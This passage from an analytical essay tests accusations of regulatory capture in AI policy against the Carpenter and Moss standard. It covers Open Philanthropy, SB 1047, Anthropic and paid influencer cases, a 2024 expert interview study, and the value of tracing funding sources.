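A motive alone does not prove capture. Carpenter and Moss compared it to a murder inquiry in which neighbours heard a father and son arguing a few days before the father died. The police should question the son, but no court should convict him on that evidence alone. Showing that somebody profited from a rule is not enough either. They quoted the economist Roger Noll, who pointed out that any regulation redistributes income, so an investigator who looks for winners is almost certain to find some. Stigler had encouraged this inference by recommending that economists work out a law's true purpose from its effects.

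Revealing documents can mislead too. In 1892 Richard Olney, a lawyer who later became attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek repeal of the law that had created the Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney expected the commission to adopt the railways' point of view. His letter shows only that one interested observer predicted the railways would capture the commission, though scholars have quoted it ever since as proof that they did. The critics of AI safety philanthropy have similar documents, such as Jeff Alstott's confidential proposal and Open Philanthropy's statement that fellows would help to draft legislation, which show what people hoped to achieve.

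The standard applies to both sides of the AI dispute. Carpenter and Moss mostly discussed companies, but they noted that activists who value something more than the public does could also capture a regulation. They described "corrosive capture", in which firms weaken or remove rules that serve the public. They acknowledged that their standard might miss some real cases. Even their best candidate, the American board that once controlled entry to the airline business, did not clearly meet it.

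Carpenter and Moss objected in particular to people who treat capture as a reason to have no regulation. Where capture only reduces a rule's benefits, they would try to limit the capture and keep the rule. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) comes close to the view they objected to when it warns that lawmakers who rush to protect the public from AI may expose it to the "more enduring danger of regulatory capture".

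AI policy experts seem to worry more about weak rules than strict ones. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed experts from government, universities, think tanks and a foundation in January and February 2024. They invited nobody who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. In 17 interviews, the experts' main concern was that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or regulation that favoured some goals too heavily over others. The interviewers showed them a list of ways companies might influence policy and asked which mattered most. Experts mentioned agenda-setting in 15 interviews, advocacy such as lobbying in 13, influence over academics in ten and influence over the media in seven.

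Most of the experts did not believe that American AI policy was captured at the time, and Wei and colleagues warned that accusations made during the debate could be premature. The experts also named 14 goals for regulation. Preventing harm came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, but the goals also included innovation, transparency and competitiveness, so people who agree on the facts may disagree about whether a policy has moved away from the public interest.

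The study records what experts believed, not what companies did, and it covers influence by industry but not by philanthropists. Its lead author was a fellow at RAND, an Open Philanthropy grantee, so a critic could apply the argument about funding to this study too. Such a critic would have the least reason to discount the finding that most experts saw no capture yet.

The table applies the three requirements to the six cases. SB 1047 has two rows because each side accused the other.

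| Case | Accused | Account of the public interest | Shift in policy | Action and intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional fellows | Open Philanthropy | Critics offered little | Congress passed no licensing law | It paid for fellows; no evidence that it directed them |
| Papers on biological weapons | Open Philanthropy | Partial: 1a3orn weighed the benefits of open models against the risks | Critics traced no change in law | It made grants; no evidence that it asked for a result |
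| SB 1047, supporters | The bill's sponsors | In dispute | The bill passed but the governor vetoed it | They helped write it; weak evidence of a profit motive |
| SB 1047, opponents | Andreessen Horowitz and other companies | In dispute | Legislators weakened the bill and the governor vetoed it | They campaigned openly; their part in the veto is unclear |
| Paid influencers | Build American AI and its backers | Critics offered little | Critics traced no change in law | Strong evidence of payment and purpose |
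| Closed laboratories | Anthropic | Partial: Sacks pointed to harm to startups | SB 53 became law but doesn't limit open weights | It lobbied for SB 53 but opposed a ban on open models |
| METR | Good Ventures and Anthropic | Critics offered little | None: METR's access is a private agreement | No public record that Good Ventures paid METR |

None of the cases meets all three requirements. The opponents of SB 1047 come closest. The best evidence in that case concerns Anthropic, which belongs to the camp that Sacks accused of wanting strict rules. Legislators limited the state's power to sue, as Anthropic had asked, and Brookings thought this weakened the bill considerably. A critic who calls this corrosive capture would have to show that the change made the bill worse for the public overall and that Anthropic meant it to. The governor also vetoed the amended bill.

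### Reasons to follow the money

Funding trails are still worth following because few people have time to check every claim in a policy debate, and knowing who gains from a claim helps them decide which to check first. Funding information is most useful for predictions and unpublished results, where there is little else to check. The Pirate Wires article gave readers a good reason to look at the audit clause, though it did not show that Hendrycks had written the clause for his own profit.

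Following the money also exposes hidden funders, so people can reassess a source they had thought was disinterested. For example, some organisations withdrew from the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition after learning that OpenAI had founded and funded it. They didn't need to think the coalition's proposals were bad to conclude that it had misled them about whose proposals they were.

A list of grants can also show which questions receive little or no funding. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* describes a survey of research projects sponsored by the food industry. About 40 percent looked at lack of exercise as a cause of problems such as obesity, and 10 percent looked at highly processed food. Even if every project was accurate, the research as a whole would still have directed attention away from the sponsors' products.

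Someone investigating AI policy in the same way would record which studies a funder's grantees did not run, as well as what they concluded. In 2023, 1a3orn found one such gap, the missing comparison with a search engine, by reading the experiments' methods, and only then looked up who had funded them.
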